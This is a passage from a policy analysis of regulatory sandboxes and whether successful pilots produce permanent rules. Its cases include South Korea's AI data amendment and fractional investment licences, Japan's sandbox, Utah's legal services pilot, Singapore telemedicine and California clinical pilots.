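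Finally, the people who run a sandbox may not write the rules. In the American cities, the officials who helped design a trial would usually also have to adopt the new message, yet most of the messages still lapsed. A sandbox team that has to persuade another department faces a further obstacle. To make this easier, the regulator could decide before the test begins which official will consider an amendment, and give that person the time and staff to draft one.

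## Whether anyone is obliged to act on the results: South Korea and Japan

South Korea has granted more than 2,500 sandbox approvals since 2019. Its rules set out in some detail how a firm may carry on after a successful test, but they are much vaguer about when a ministry has to change the rule that was suspended for the test. Japan tells its ministries to act on the results, but it has run very few tests.

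### How a Korean test ends

Six ministries share the South Korean sandbox, which covers eight fields, according to Yun's *Care Robots* (2026), a report for the business daily Edaily. In the version for information technology, a company can first ask which rules apply to its product, and the government must answer within 30 days. If a rule blocks the product, the company can apply for a test exemption, which suspends the rule while the company checks that the product is safe. The exemption normally lasts two years, and the company can renew it once. The company may instead get a temporary permit, which the law firm Shin & Kim describes as permission to sell a product under relaxed conditions. 구's *규제특례사업 사고 피해자 보호 강화…‘연구개발특구법’ 개정안 국무회의 의결* reports that one such permit let manufacturers supply explosives for private rocket launches on time, and that the government then revised the law.

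By 2021 the first exemptions were close to expiring, and firms whose tests had gone well could have been forced to close because the law had not changed. *'Regulatory Sandbox' Temporary Approval Introduced... Preventing Business Suspension Even After Expiration* (Kwon) reports that the government amended the rules of the trade ministry's sandbox to prevent this. A firm now asks the ministry responsible for the rule to revise it, and the exemption does not expire while that ministry decides whether a revision is necessary. If the firm has shown that its product is safe and the revision has begun, the firm can move to a temporary permit that lasts until the revision is complete.

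This protects a firm from slow lawmaking, but only once the ministry has agreed to change the rule. A ministry that sees no need for a change can still let the exemption run out.

The permit also gives officials less reason to hurry. They might act quickly if a business with thousands of customers were about to close, but the permit lets it continue indefinitely.

### What the counts measure

By June 2026 the government had granted 2,518 approvals and had finished revising the law for 617 of them (24.5 per cent), according to Asia Today's *조건부 허가 핑퐁에 사업 고사...본질 벗어난 평가가 싹 자른다*. The record looks far better in the regulation-free zones, areas outside the capital region where local governments can have particular rules suspended. There, the authorities had amended 63 of the 77 laws put forward for revision (82 per cent), as 오 (2026) reported for the news agency Newspim.

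The same record can produce both kinds of figure. Suppose a government has approved 100 tests, of which 60 are still running. Of the 40 that have finished, 30 went well and 10 went badly. Each of the 30 successful firms needed a change to one of six laws, with five firms per law, and the government has amended five of the six.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Approvals followed by a new rule, out of all approvals (25 of 100) | 25% |
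| Approvals followed by a new rule, out of finished tests (25 of 40) | 62.5% |
| Laws amended, out of laws put forward (5 of 6) | 83% |
| Laws amended, out of all approvals (5 of 100) | 5% |

The zones' own figures vary in the same way. In June 2026 the ministry that oversees them counted 136 exemptions and 62 revisions, according to 김 in *규제자유특구 기업 부담 줄인다…과도한 조건 부과 제한*. That is a rate of 46 per cent, whereas almost the same number of revisions gives 82 per cent when divided by the 77 laws on the list. That list excludes any exemption that never led to a request for revision, perhaps because the test failed or has not finished. So the 82 per cent mainly shows that the government usually revises a law once somebody has formally proposed a change.

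The national figure of 24.5 per cent makes the system look worse than it is. By January 2022 the government had granted 632 approvals, according to Smart City Korea's *3 years of regulatory sandbox implementation, publication of regulatory sandbox white paper*. The other three quarters came later, and most of those exemptions could still have been within their four-year terms in June 2026.

Repeated approvals lower the figure further. Yun found several exemptions for near-identical services, such as urban storage and electronic meetings for redevelopment projects. Since April 2025 the information technology sandbox has had a faster procedure for such copies, which gives the agency responsible for the rule 15 days to review them instead of 30. This helps rivals, because the first firm has the market to itself for less time. But each copy adds an approval to the count without raising a new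 question about the law. If the easier procedure satisfies most of the firms that want to enter, fewer of them will press for a general rule.

A better measure would be the share of expired exemptions that led to a revision. The government says this share is high, but Asia Today reports the claim without a figure. A rough upper limit for the 632 approvals made by January 2022 is 98 per cent, which assumes that all 617 revisions concerned those approvals. The real share is probably lower, because ministries revise some rules early, so some of the 617 revisions probably concern later approvals.

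The government has revised rules early from the start. Lee reports in *Acceleration of 'Regulatory Sandbox' Legal Revisions... 9 Completed, 64 in Preparation* that by April 2020, fifteen months after the sandbox opened, it had completed revisions for nine of the first 227 approvals. One change let cafés use four edible colourings in 3D-printed latte art. Another let people training for construction machinery licences practise on virtual-reality simulators. The government could make such changes by amending decrees and notices, without a vote in the National Assembly, but they carry the same weight as a new Act in the official count.

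### From raw video to a new law

One of the most important general rules to follow the Korean tests concerns the video that companies use to train robots and self-driving cars. The software has to learn from people's posture and small movements, so footage altered to hide their identities is often not good enough, as 방 (2026) explains in *"AI용 데이터 쉽게 활용"...특례 신설 개보위법 개정안 국회 통과*. But a company that had collected personal data for one purpose could use it for another only if it first removed or disguised the identifying details, had some other legal basis, or got separate consent, which a delivery company can hardly get from every pedestrian its robots pass.

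Kakao Mobility, which runs a taxi app, and Woowa Brothers, which runs a food delivery app, received sandbox exemptions that let them train AI on the original footage. The exemptions lasted two years, or four at most. In January and March 2025, members of the National Assembly introduced two bills to create a permanent legal basis. A committee merged them, and the Assembly passed the result on 20 August 2026 as an amendment to the Personal Information Protection Act.

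Under the amendment, a company or public body may ask the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), the data protection authority, for permission to use data it has lawfully collected to develop or improve AI. BKL's *National Assembly Passes PIPA Amendment* (2026), a law firm's briefing, sets out three conditions, all of which the applicant must meet:

1. Developing the AI would be difficult with anonymised or pseudonymised data.
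2. The applicant has put the required safeguards in place.
3. The purpose includes a public or social benefit or the protection of people's interests, and there is a manifestly low risk of unjustifiably harming anyone's interests.

The PIPC then decides which ordinary protections to lift. It must publish the applicant's identity and the main points it reviewed, and restrict use of the data if the applicant breaks the conditions.

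The PIPC's own account, *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026), suggests that the sandbox contributed to this. It cites exemptions for self-driving robots and for services that detect telephone fraud, and says that such exemptions were temporary and that laws meant to promote industry did not protect privacy well enough. The officials had therefore learned something about both the demand for a permanent rule and the form it should take.

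The new procedure also has the same deadlines as the information technology sandbox. The PIPC will have 30 days to decide on a new kind of application and 15 days if it has already reviewed a similar one, as agencies do when they review sandbox applications. The provision for similar cases was not in a January 2026 draft but was in the March version, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI 학습 데이터 빗장 푼다…개인정보 AI 특례, 절차·기준 모호성은 숙제* (2026). The drafters may have copied it from the sandbox, or they may have used a familiar timetable without thinking of the sandbox tests.

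There is less sign that the test results mattered. The PIPC's announcement mentions the AI industry's long-standing demand for training data and the wish to compete with other countries, both of which would have existed without a sandbox. It does not mention how much the original footage improved the robots or whether anyone misused it. The tests probably helped by turning a general complaint into specific cases and giving officials practice in setting conditions. The Assembly might well have passed a similar law anyway, but perhaps later or with fewer safeguards.

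It also helped that no established business depended on the old rule. As 권 (2026) points out in *AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야*, the people with most to lose were those in the footage, who had never applied to join a test. Civil society groups and a trade union confederation campaigned against the bill, and one coalition said it would let industry acquire personal data in effect for free (Kyunghyang Shinmun, *내 정보, 동의도 없이 AI에 제공…개보법 개정안 우려 확산*). But each pedestrian has much less at stake than a professional defending an income, so the bill's easy passage is weak evidence that the tests had shown the change to be harmless.

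The amendment goes further than a renewed waiver because it has no expiry date and anyone who meets its conditions can apply. But companies still need approval to use the footage. Min (2026) argues in *Trusting the regulator, not the rules* that the amendment moves the decision to the regulator, which will decide case by case. In that respect it resembles the individual permissions Canada gives crypto platforms, although the Korean criteria are in a statute and the PIPC has to publish its decisions.

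It also does not take effect until six months after promulgation, so nobody can yet say whether people will use it. The law professor Lee So-eun said at a seminar in March that companies rarely rely on an existing clause about "legitimate interests" because its criteria are vague, and that the phrase about low risk could cause the same problem.

Some tests will probably need exemptions even after the amendment takes effect. The amendment covers the reuse of data that a company has already collected lawfully, and BKL warns that new collection and sharing with third parties need separate analysis. In May 2026 the science ministry approved a test of an AI system for trauma patients, many of whom arrive unconscious. The hospital films them first and asks for consent afterwards, so the difficulty arises when the data is collected, before any reuse.

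### Shared lodging and the missing power to compel

By contrast, businesses that rent rooms in private homes to Korean guests were still operating under test exemptions in September 2026 because legislation had been delayed, according to Yun, although the business model was more than ten years old. In its white paper on the sandbox, *규제샌드박스 백서* (2022), the government had presented such lodging as a breakthrough on a disputed issue, but it had only given permission to test it. Since the white paper dates from March 2022, the arrangement as a whole had lasted longer than the four years normally allowed for one exemption.

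Yun notes that the law does not require ministries to finish revising a rule before the exemption ends. Park Se-hun of the Korea Legislation Research Institute told a meeting of small businesses in June that nobody had the power to order a ministry to revise its law. The body that runs a sandbox often suspends another ministry's rule, and it can ask that ministry for a permanent change but cannot require one. There have been similar delays in property investment, where the platform Lucentblock had to extend its exemption while it waited for a permanent licensing system.

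Disputes between ministries can delay a test before it starts. A start-up that makes AI care robots sought an exemption in May 2026 and was still in preliminary talks four months later, partly because officials could not agree whether the robot was a medical device or a welfare device. KT, a telephone company, waited more than a year for ministries to agree on a local phone service that uses the mobile network. The 30-day limit did not help either firm much, because it starts only when a firm formally applies.

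The conditions of an approval can also block a project. Choi Ji-young, who represents the Korea Startup Forum, described a digital identity service that the government had approved for no more than 1,000 bank accounts. The bank wanted a higher limit before it would sign a contract, but the ministry wanted the contract before it would raise the limit. The project failed, and no test showed whether the service was safe.

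Firms at the June meeting also said that investors value a business less when its permission may run out. British sandbox firms had found it easier to raise money soon after admission, but the Korean firms were describing a later stage, when a firm needs money to grow and nobody knows whether its business will remain legal.

### A duty that the government has promised

The speakers in June proposed several remedies. An official from the small-business ministry's ombudsman office suggested letting a firm with a proven product keep its temporary permit regardless of what the National Assembly did. That would save the firm but turn the test into a standing exemption for one company.

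Koo Ja-hyun of the Korea Development Institute, a government think tank, proposed protecting officials from blame if they led a change in the law after a successful test. An official who relaxes a rule may be blamed for the next accident, but delay is unlikely to harm anyone's career. Since April 2025, the information technology sandbox has protected officials who actively process applications, unless they act with intent or gross negligence. Koo's proposal would cover the later and riskier decision to change the rule. Business representatives asked for a committee under the president that could settle disputes between ministries and make the final decision.

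On 20 August 2026, the day the data protection amendment passed, Prime Minister Han Seong-sook said the government would make it compulsory to revise laws after tests. She also promised a single office to help applicants.

The measures that followed mostly concern entry to the sandbox. In September an Assembly committee approved a bill to cut approval times for some tests in research zones from 90–150 days to 30–60, according to SBS's *김현 대표 발의한 'AI·데이터 혁신 3법' 과방위 통과*. On 23 October a presidential committee on regulation discussed a bill for new special zones with about 320 exemptions, shorter sandbox reviews and more flexible test periods. 김 (2026), in *초광역특구에 규제특례 320개…로봇·자율차·바이오 규제 푼다*, lists no duty to revise rules among the measures, and reports that the government was still drafting most of the changes that need a statute. If admission became faster but revision did not, the 24.5 per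 cent would fall further.

A duty to revise would also need careful wording. The law can require a minister to submit a bill, but it cannot make the Assembly pass it. A ministry also should not have to relax a rule when the test has shown that the rule protects people. A requirement like the French one for statutory experiments would suit such cases better, because it obliges the authorities to make a decision without prescribing what they decide.

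A penalty default could make the ministry meet a deadline. For instance, if it missed the deadline, the exemption could open automatically to every firm that meets the same conditions until the ministry published its decision.

### Japan's duty and its empty year

Japan created its sandbox in 2018 and made it permanent in 2021. A firm's application must propose how the rule could change without giving up what it protects, and the minister responsible for that rule decides whether to certify the test. After the test, ministries "shall take legislative and other actions" to remove or relax rules where the results make this necessary, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *The Regulatory Sandbox*. This is close to the duty that South Korea lacks, though the ministries presumably judge for themselves what is necessary.

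Unlike Korean tests, Japanese tests normally have to comply with existing law. A firm can request a special exemption, but preparing the test then takes longer. Riding an electric scooter on a public road without a licence was illegal, so one company tested its scooters on a university campus. Estate agents who wanted to deliver rental documents electronically also sent a signed paper copy.

The estate agents could learn most of what they needed this way, since their customers received the electronic documents in real transactions. The scooter test was less informative, because a campus has less traffic than a city street. But a firm that has broken no rule has no exemption to renew, so it cannot settle into a protected position as a Korean firm can. It still needs a general rule before it can start the business.

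By March 2025 the ministries had certified 33 plans, and the list suggests that the duty does not always lead to a quick answer. Taisho, a drug company, had a test of vending machines for non-prescription medicines certified in April 2021 and another in February 2025, though the second may have addressed a question that the first left open. Seven of the plans, certified over three years, concerned legal requirements for electronic transactions recorded on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. Repeated tests could give a ministry a better basis for a rule, but they also somewhat resemble South Korea's repeated approvals.

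Japan's economy ministry (METI) certified no sandbox plans in the fiscal year that ended in March 2026, according to its *規制のサンドボックス制度、グレーゾーン解消制度及び新事業特例制度の活用結果（令和8年1月～3月）* (2026). The figure covers only cases that METI handled, so other ministries may have certified some. Over the same year, METI answered 15 enquiries under a separate procedure for firms unsure whether a rule covers their plans. Since the two schemes began, it has certified 21 sandbox plans and answered 302 enquiries.

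A formal enquiry is quick once a firm has filed it. The three that METI listed for early 2026, on insurance, gambling-related services and computer security, each took three to four weeks. Filing one is harder. METI received 125 requests for preliminary consultation between late June 2024 and March 2025, of which 21 led to a formal enquiry and 18 to an answer. In 26 cases, more than six months had passed since talks with the responsible ministry began. Some of the other firms may have got what they needed informally, and others may have given up.

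Firms probably prefer enquiries to tests partly because an enquiry can establish that they are free to start, which may be all they wanted. But if the answer is that the rule applies, the rule stays unchanged and the firm needs another way to challenge it.

The duty may also help explain why Japan has so few tests. A minister who certifies a plan accepts that the results may require the ministry to change its own rules, and a cautious ministry can avoid this by discouraging the application. The low number could also reflect the work of designing a lawful test or a lack of demand, and the figures do not show how much each factor matters. South Korea would face the same risk if it imposed a duty to revise rules but left each ministry free to keep firms out.

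## Whether incumbents can block or take over the change: legal services and property investment

A ministry that delays a rule change mostly avoids work and risk, but incumbents have more at stake because a new rule may cut their income. American lawyers faced this threat when several states considered letting people who are not lawyers own law firms. In South Korea, stock exchanges won the licences for a market that a start-up had spent years building.

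### Who may own a law firm

Two kinds of rules protect American lawyers from competition. One bars non-lawyers from practising law, which in Utah includes advising people on how the law applies to their own circumstances. The other, Rule 5.4 of the profession's code of conduct, stops lawyers from sharing fees with non-lawyers or letting them own part of a firm, which keeps out capital and competitors. Lawyers defend Rule 5.4 by arguing that an investor might press for a quick settlement when the client would do better to wait.

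State supreme courts generally write these rules, so a court can start a pilot without the legislature. In August 2020 all five justices of Utah's Supreme Court voted for a two-year sandbox, according to LawNext's *In Historic Vote Utah Supreme Court Approves Sweeping Changes in Legal Services* (2020). They hoped new kinds of provider would help people who could not get a lawyer. Nine months later they extended the pilot to August 2027. By the time of the extension, the sandbox had approved 28 providers, according to LawNext's *Utah Sandbox OKs Two Programs Enabling Non Lawyers to Give Legal Advice* (2021).

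Arizona's Supreme Court abolished Rule 5.4 without a pilot. In the state, a firm with outside owners needs a licence and must appoint a lawyer to check that it follows the rules. California's legislature stopped the state bar's work on a sandbox in 2022, before any firm could test anything. A narrower proposal from December 2024 would let non-lawyers at legal aid organisations give free advice, but California had not adopted it by early 2026.

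Opponents in Arizona would therefore have to get the old rule restored, while those in Utah can wait for the pilot to expire. A jurisdiction can also allow outside ownership without first running a pilot, as the District of Columbia has done in a limited form since 1991.

### Why Utah narrowed its pilot

By early 2024 Utah had received 105 applications and approved 51, and participants had provided more than 76,000 services, according to the *Utah Sandbox Evaluation* by IAALS, a legal research institute at the University of Denver. In 2024 the court began a second phase focused on the needs of Utah consumers. It closed the part of the sandbox meant for firms whose only novelty was outside ownership, and about 19 of these firms received waivers of Rule 5.4 instead. The sandbox turned down roughly 90 per cent of applications in the second phase.

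The court later set up a committee to plan for the end of the pilot. In its interim report, included in the Utah Supreme Court's *Full Committee Meeting* (2026), the committee found that some firms from outside Utah had used the sandbox to market themselves, often with no clear benefit to people in the state. No firm with outside owners had shown a measurable effect on access to legal help, and the committee thought this had probably turned the court against the model. The pilot also needed more supervision than the court could pay for. Two full-time employees did most of the work, and a volunteer board met once a month to review applications.

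There was little sign that clients had suffered. IAALS found very few complaints relative to the number of services provided. The committee was reluctant to rely on this finding because the early data were poor and nobody collects comparable figures for ordinary lawyers. A client unhappy with a traditional firm may complain to the bar, sue, or do nothing, and no single office counts all three.

Arizona's record has similar gaps. Utah's committee knew of no published figures on whether Arizona's reform had made legal services easier to get. Rasa Legal, which helps people clear their criminal records, told the committee it had received no complaints in Utah or Arizona, but this is a single company reporting on itself.

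Poor data hurt the newcomers more than the lawyers. The Utah Supreme Court's *Rule 5.4 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that in April 2026 members of the committee's group on Rule 5.4 agreed there was not enough evidence of a direct benefit to access and noted a "shrinking appetite" for broad reform. Nobody had to produce evidence that Rule 5.4 itself helps clients. The old rule stays in place by default when a pilot is inconclusive, so incumbents benefit from poor measurement even if they did nothing to cause it.

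IAALS was more positive and concluded that the sandbox had made progress in expanding access. The two findings are compatible because IAALS evaluated the whole sandbox, while the committee was judging outside ownership. Nick Stiles, one of the committee's chairs, said that the court had collected the data to regulate the participants, not to study access to justice.

Lawyers' organisations had plenty of opportunity to influence these decisions. In January 2022, according to Eisenberg's *The Sandbox* (2022), the state's trial lawyers' association asked one of its members to lead an investigation of the sandbox and suggest changes that would benefit consumers. The Utah State Bar came to house the sandbox's operations, and its general counsel and one of its commissioners sit on the nine-member group on Rule 5.4. Nobody on the group's membership list is identified as working for a firm with outside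 owners. But the committee's stated reasons for the retreat are plausible without any lobbying, and a regulator with two employees might have narrowed the scheme anyway.

### What may outlast Utah's sandbox

The 19 or so waivers end with the sandbox on 14 August 2027 unless the court finds good cause to extend them. Until then the firms may not change their ownership significantly, which makes it hard to bring in a new investor. The office has little contact with the firms and cannot tell which waivers are still in use.

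The group on Rule 5.4 has considered letting the old rule return, replacing it with a broad or narrow exception, and writing a new rule that protects firms if they behave in specified ways. In February 2026 its ideas included a 49 per cent limit on outside ownership and simple registration instead of vetting. In April the members were leaning against broad reform, but some reconsidered in May after hearing from firms with outside owners, according to the May minutes in the Utah Supreme Court's *Workgroup Meeting* (2026).

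Rasa was one of these firms. It charges $500 to clear a record and has served tens of thousands of people, largely by automating the work. Its representative said the engineers it needs earn $300,000 to $400,000 a year and it could not attract them without offering a share in the company. The other firm, Arete, offers legal, tax and financial advice in Arizona. Its representative strongly supported outside ownership but worried about it in personal injury work, where investors press for returns and firms spend heavily on marketing. This concern gives some support to the lawyers' case for Rule 5.4, at least in personal injury work, because it comes from someone who benefits from the reform.

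By late August Rasa had left Utah's sandbox of its own accord. The group on Rule 5.4 had reached no formal conclusion in May.

The sandbox may have a more lasting effect on free legal advice. It let charities and universities train people such as social workers to advise on debt, housing and protection from violent partners. The committee is designing a permanent licence for these community justice advocates, which would belong to the advocate rather than the employer. Employers could pay their advocates, but the advocates could not charge for advice. Lawyers lose little business this way, because most people who seek free advice about a debt would not have hired a lawyer. Gradualists would expect this change to meet less resistance than outside ownership. However, there are still so few advocates that 92 per cent of the judges and court commissioners who answered a survey had never come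 across one.

Another group has drafted a permanent exception for legal software, including AI. Its August 2026 proposal, in the Utah Supreme Court's *Workgroup Meeting* (2026), would let anyone offer such software after warning users that it is not a lawyer, that what they tell it is not confidential, and that it can make mistakes.

The sandbox contributed little to this proposal. It approved one service designed to work with little or no help from lawyers, but that service never opened. Meanwhile, people began using ChatGPT and similar programs for legal advice, and nobody applied for permission. The group modeled its proposal on a Texas statute that already exempts software carrying a warning, and it learned more from companies outside the sandbox than from those inside it. If the court adopts the exception, a general rule will have followed the pilot without being based on its results.

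### Two licences for a market Lucentblock had tested

Fractional investment lets people buy a small share of an asset such as an office building or a song's copyright. Lucentblock, a Korean start-up founded in 2018, ran a platform where customers bought and traded shares in buildings. It received its sandbox exemption in 2021. A trust company held each building and issued certificates to investors, while Lucentblock recruited the investors and ran the trading. This arrangement became the industry standard, according to The Korea Times' *Pioneer to outsider* (2026). The platform attracted 500,000 customers and raised about 30 billion won (roughly $23 million).

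South Korea then created permanent rules for the business. In June 2025 it allowed licensed companies to issue the certificates, and in September the Financial Services Commission (FSC), the financial regulator, announced a separate licence for platforms where people trade them. A firm that had done both in the sandbox now had to choose one. The separation has a sensible purpose, since a company that sells shares in a building and also runs the market for them could favour its own product.

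The Financial Services Commission (FSC) would grant at most two trading licences in this round. Its *FSC Plans to Issue New License for Fractional Investment Trading Platform Services* (2025) explains that the market was young and small, so concentrating buyers and sellers in one or two places would produce better prices and make investments easier to compare. If applicants outnumbered licences, an outside panel would score them against one another.

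The Korea Exchange, which runs the country's main stock market, led one of the three applicants, a consortium called KDX with more than 20 securities firms. Nextrade, a newer exchange whose 34 founding investors included securities firms and financial groups, led a second consortium called NXT. The third applicant was Lucentblock. In February 2026 the FSC gave preliminary licences to NXT and KDX. NXT had scored 750 out of 1,000 points, KDX 725 and Lucentblock 653, according to ZDNet Korea's *금융위, 조각투자 장외거래소 예비인가 NXT·KDX에 내줘* (2026).

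Lucentblock lost on capital and its business plan. 박 reports in *STO장외거래소 2곳 인가…'기술탈취 의혹' NXT는 조건부* that the two winners scored 90 and 100 for capital, while Lucentblock scored 70. For the business plan, which was worth 300 points, the winners scored 195 and 205 and Lucentblock 127. Lucentblock was at least 88 points behind KDX on these two items but only 72 behind overall, so it must have done better than KDX on the remaining items taken together. One of those items gave up to 50 points for being able to start quickly, and the FSC had included it so that sandbox firms could benefit from their experience. The FSC also counted venture funds' investments as Lucentblock's own capital, which it would not normally do.

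### The regulator's case and the objections

The FSC, unusually, published 19 pages of reasons. According to Park, in *Fractional investment license mentioned by President Lee*, it said that Lucentblock had much less capital than its rivals and uncertain plans for raising more. In the FSC's view, the company knew how to run a platform but had no long-term strategy for operating a market open to every issuer, and its internal rules were inadequate. The FSC also objected that the largest shareholder and related parties held 51 per cent, a figure Lucentblock disputes.

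These concerns are serious because the failure of a market that serves the whole industry would stop other firms from trading, unlike the failure of a platform that sells its own products to its own customers. Lucentblock ran such a platform in the sandbox without an accident, but the test could not show how the company would cope with many issuers, or with a crisis that needed more money than it had.

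The FSC's argument for concentrating trade supports having few platforms, but it is a weaker reason for excluding Lucentblock because it doesn't support choosing them by ranking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform needs 5 billion won of capital to be safe, a start-up has 8 billion, and two exchanges have 50 billion each. The start-up would meet a fixed requirement but score lower on capital than both exchanges in a ranking. Established institutions will usually win a contest in which more capital earns more points, even when the extra money adds little protection.

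Lucentblock's chief executive, Huh Se-young, objected that plans on paper had counted for more than years of real trading. He said the Korea Exchange had run a sandbox market for such investments for two years without listing a single product. He also accused Nextrade of obtaining confidential information while pretending to consider an investment, then applying for the licence two or three weeks later. According to Nextrade, the competition authority, the Fair Trade Commission, found in June that there was no evidence Nextrade had used Lucentblock's technology (Moon, 2026, *NXT Consortium cleared of tech theft allegations*).

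The cap remains in dispute. In October members of both main parties asked in the National Assembly who had decided to limit the number of licences to two. The FSC had said in earlier papers that the commission voted on the decision, but later corrected them to say that its chairman made it, according to 김, in *루센트블록, 조각투자 장외거래소 인가 논란 재점화…27일 긴급 기자회견*. The correction does not establish that the cap was unlawful. On 9 November a group of young lawyers said it would request the documents and called for rejected firms to be allowed to correct their shortcomings and reapply.

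### A lasting rule without its pioneer

South Korea got much further than Utah. The licence is permanent, and in January 2026 the Assembly passed a law that will also let companies record such investments on a blockchain from early 2027. The change is likely to outlast the officials behind it, but it does not yet pass all four tests of durability, because a qualified third platform cannot enter during this round and the new exchanges have not opened. NXT had hoped to start in the last quarter of 2026, but by the end of October the industry was aiming for 2027.

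Lucentblock has suspended new transactions and now only pays dividends and manages buildings for its existing customers. It would have to give up trading for good once a licensed exchange opened. It had earlier applied for a licence to issue certificates, but withdrew to compete for the trading licence. It could still apply again, and five other sandbox firms had applied by February. One of the five, Musicow, which sells shares in music royalties, also joined the NXT consortium. The new rules therefore did not shut out every sandbox firm, but start-ups willing to work under an exchange had a better chance than those that wanted to run one.

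Investors may not mind who runs the market. If the winners offer lower fees and safer trading, the test will have served the public even though Lucentblock lost. But its loss may deter other start-ups from spending years in a sandbox, or lead them to press for a lasting private exemption, which would be worse for their competitors than a general rule.

### How incumbents respond, and what limits them

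Incumbents can try to keep newcomers out altogether. Research cited in Utah's draft on legal software found that lawyers report unauthorised practice more often than consumers do, which suggests that protecting business is part of the motive. A written exception with clear conditions makes such reports less threatening to newcomers. A court that controls its own rules can also start a pilot over lawyers' objections, as Utah's did, but a legislature can still intervene, as California's did. Firms that want change can also turn to the legislature. Utah's group on Rule 5.4 noted that they might do so if the court and the bar did not act, as had happened in Colorado.

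Incumbents can also let newcomers in but limit their growth. Since 2019 Utah has licensed paralegals to handle some family, eviction and debt cases without a lawyer. To meet lawyers' concerns and give the courts some oversight, it largely restricted them to official forms. The online system that supplied the forms later closed, but the restriction stayed, and the number of licensed paralegals has stagnated. The licence never went through the sandbox and has no expiry date, so it is permanent, but it is little used. Besides the restriction to forms, training was expensive, few people knew the licence existed, and its early champions had moved on. Colorado, which has kept up publicity and lets its paralegals draft original documents, has done better. It recently let them take part in court hearings as well, after judges grew frustrated with the earlier limits. A fixed date for reviewing each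 restriction would give newcomers a similar chance to have it lifted without waiting for judges to object.

Some incumbents get the benefits of reform without changing the rule. Large American law firms have begun to consider splitting in two, with lawyers owning the legal practice and outside investors backing a separate company that provides its staff and technology. This would give the firms with the most influence over Rule 5.4 less reason to want it changed, while charities and solo lawyers may not be able to make the same arrangement.

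Finally, incumbents can compete for the permanent licence, as the Korean exchanges did. The FSC gave sandbox firms extra points, which reduced their disadvantage but did not remove it. A regulator could do more by publishing the minimum requirements when it admits a firm to the sandbox, so that the firm has several years to raise the capital. The regulator may not know in 2021 what a market will need in 2026, and it should be free to raise the requirements if the test reveals new risks. But it could promise a date for the next round of licences and tell a rejected firm what it must fix. Lucentblock says it wants a similar second chance to apply and does not want the FSC to revoke the winners' licences. The FSC has said it will consider further licences when the new law takes effect.

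## Healthcare pilots: telemedicine, new clinical roles and medical software

Doctors hold exclusive rights much as American lawyers do, and medical regulators have a further reason for caution because a failed experiment can injure a patient. Health authorities have still run pilots on video consultations, a procedure reserved for doctors, and software that changes after approval. Singapore and California adopted lasting general rules. An American agency tested a new way to approve software for five years, then concluded that it lacked the power to adopt the method. A British programme has yet to produce a rule that clearly came from its tests.

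### Singapore's sandbox for telemedicine

In April 2018 Singapore's Ministry of Health opened a sandbox for telemedicine, in which a doctor diagnoses or treats a patient remotely. At the launch, the ministry announced that it planned to license telemedicine once the sandbox had succeeded (*MOH Launches First Regulatory Sandbox to Support Development of Telemedicine*, 2018).

According to Conventus Law (2018), the statute that then governed clinics did not cover these services, so providers did not need an exemption from any rule. Joining the sandbox meant accepting safety conditions that rivals outside it could ignore. In return, a provider got an early view of the coming rules and a chance to influence them. A telemedicine provider that already checks every patient's identity gains when its rivals have to do the same, whereas Tiller, the pensions start-up, had reason not to want its rivals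 to get the same waiver.

Singapore's Ministry of Health closed the sandbox in February 2021. By then, 11 providers had carried out more than 40,000 consultations without any reports of major safety problems, according to the ministry's *Voluntary Listing of Direct Telemedicine Service Providers* (2021). If serious harm occurred at random and was always reported, that record would make a rate above about 1 in 13,000 consultations unlikely. But the true rate could have been higher, because a patient whose illness a doctor missed on screen may go to hospital weeks later and never tell the provider. The 11 providers together also handled only about 40 consultations a day, and they knew that the ministry would later decide on their licences.

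The sandbox was more useful for working out procedures. The ministry and the providers concluded, for example, that doctors should confirm a patient's identity by live video and ask at the start for the patient's exact location in case an ambulance is needed. The ministry put these lessons into a free online course in March 2020, and more than 6,200 people completed it within a year.

The licence was not ready when the sandbox closed, so the ministry published a list of providers that had promised to follow its safety measures and whose doctors had taken the course. Almost 500 had joined by late February 2021. The list was voluntary, but from that April only listed providers could offer certain government subsidies, or draw on patients' medical savings accounts, for video check-ups of chronic conditions. Providers that had never been in the sandbox could therefore work on the same terms as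 those that had. South Korea's temporary permits, by contrast, cover only the firm that ran the test, and its rivals must wait for the law to change.

Sidley's *Singapore to License Telemedicine Service Providers from 2022* (2021) reports that Singapore's Ministry of Health planned to license telemedicine from 2022 under a new Healthcare Services Act, which the government was bringing into force in three phases. Tromp (2026), who compared several health sandboxes, dates the resulting legislation to 2023. Providers of direct care now need a licence, but companies that only supply video software or handle payments do not, according to the ministry's *Licensing Telemedicine Service under HCSA*. The law firm DLA Piper lists the online course among the requirements for doctors who treat patients remotely.

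That requirement is good evidence that the sandbox influenced the rule, because the course grew out of the sandbox. But the ministry had intended to license telemedicine from the start, so the sandbox probably affected the licence's requirements more than the decision to introduce it.

Doctors had little reason to oppose the change. Existing clinics could offer video consultations themselves once their doctors had taken the course, and the ministry presented telemedicine as an aid to general practitioners. The COVID-19 pandemic gave clinics a strong reason to treat patients remotely, which may explain why so many providers joined the list. It cannot explain the decision to create a licence, which came two years earlier.

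A clean record in the sandbox did not guarantee good behaviour later. In 2024 the ministry said it would revoke the licence of MaNaDr Clinic after investigating its very short teleconsultations, according to Magzter's *Telemedicine Providers Under Fire for Unethically Short Consultations*. A provider called MaNaDr had joined the sandbox in September 2018. Providers are less tempted to rush when they see few patients and the ministry is watching closely. One consultant has since proposed a five-minute minimum for a first consultation. The ministry could have used the sandbox to compare missed diagnoses in short and long consultations, but only if somebody had foreseen the problem. Licensing gave the ministry a way to act once the problem appeared.

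South Korea has used its regulation-free zones for a narrower kind of remote medicine, in which staff take X-rays in areas with poor medical services and someone elsewhere reads them. 오 lists this among the businesses that the old rules held back but that can now enter the market. The service probably takes little work away from local doctors, because it operates where there are few of them.

### Nurses and midwives in California

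California tests new clinical roles through a standing programme called the Health Workforce Pilot Projects. The state waives legal limits on what a profession may do so that applicants can train people for new work and evaluate how they do it. Project 171 trained nurse practitioners, certified nurse-midwives and physician assistants to perform early abortions by aspiration, which uses suction. Only doctors could lawfully perform the procedure outside the pilot. California had let these three professions, which require advanced clinical training, provide abortions with medication since 2002, according to the Center for American Progress (2015), a think tank that favours wider access to abortion.

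The University of California, San Francisco applied in 2005 to run the project and began it in March 2007, after public hearings. Weitz, Taylor and colleagues compared 5,812 procedures by doctors with 5,675 by the newly trained staff, at four Planned Parenthood affiliates and at Kaiser Permanente of Northern California. They counted every complication within four weeks.

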